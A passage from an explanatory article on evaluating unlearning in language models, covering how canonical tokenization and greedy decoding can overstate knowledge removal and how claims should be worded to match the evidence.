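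Large developers may also see little benefit to ordinary performance from BPE-dropout. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) found that it helped mainly when training data was scarce. Geh and colleagues note that models trained with BPE-dropout should spread more probability over non-canonical sequences. An evaluator therefore has more reason to compute the marginal for these models, even if their answers depend less on how the prompt is split.

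### Wording a claim about unlearning

The worst case across tokenizations matters more for unlearning, because the model starts out with the knowledge. A model that never learned a fact can produce it only by luck, however the prompt is tokenized. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, found that tests using only canonical prompts overstated how much knowledge localized editing and unlearning had removed from open-weight models. High perplexity on the text a model was meant to forget can also overstate removal if the evaluator computed it only from canonical tokens.

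Tests that use a single output per question have led to similar overstatements. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) examined a Llama 2 model after unlearning of the Harry Potter books. Greedy decoding suggested that no information was left, but sampled outputs still included correct answers. *Leak@k* (2025) adds that averaging over samples hides the effect of repeated attempts.

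Even a model that never produced the answer would not necessarily have lost the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training data from a model's parameters from suppressing its outputs. *Position* (2026) argues that only removal deserves the name "unlearning", and that the standard for it is a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. The wording of a claim should match the evidence behind it:

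| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model rarely gives these answers to ordinary prompts | Many sampled outputs for canonical prompts |
| Someone who asks 100 times is unlikely to get an answer | The chance of at least one success in 100 samples |
| No tokenization of these prompts brings the answers back | An upper bound over all tokenizations |
| The data no longer influences the model | A comparison with a model retrained without it |

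Nobody can yet compute a useful upper bound for a full-sized model, so the developer of an open-weight model can't support the third claim. The developer can report how many tokenizations the evaluators searched and whether they found more correct answers than the same search did in a model that never saw the data. If the tests used only canonical prompts, it is accurate to describe the knowledge as "suppressed for canonical prompts" rather than "removed".
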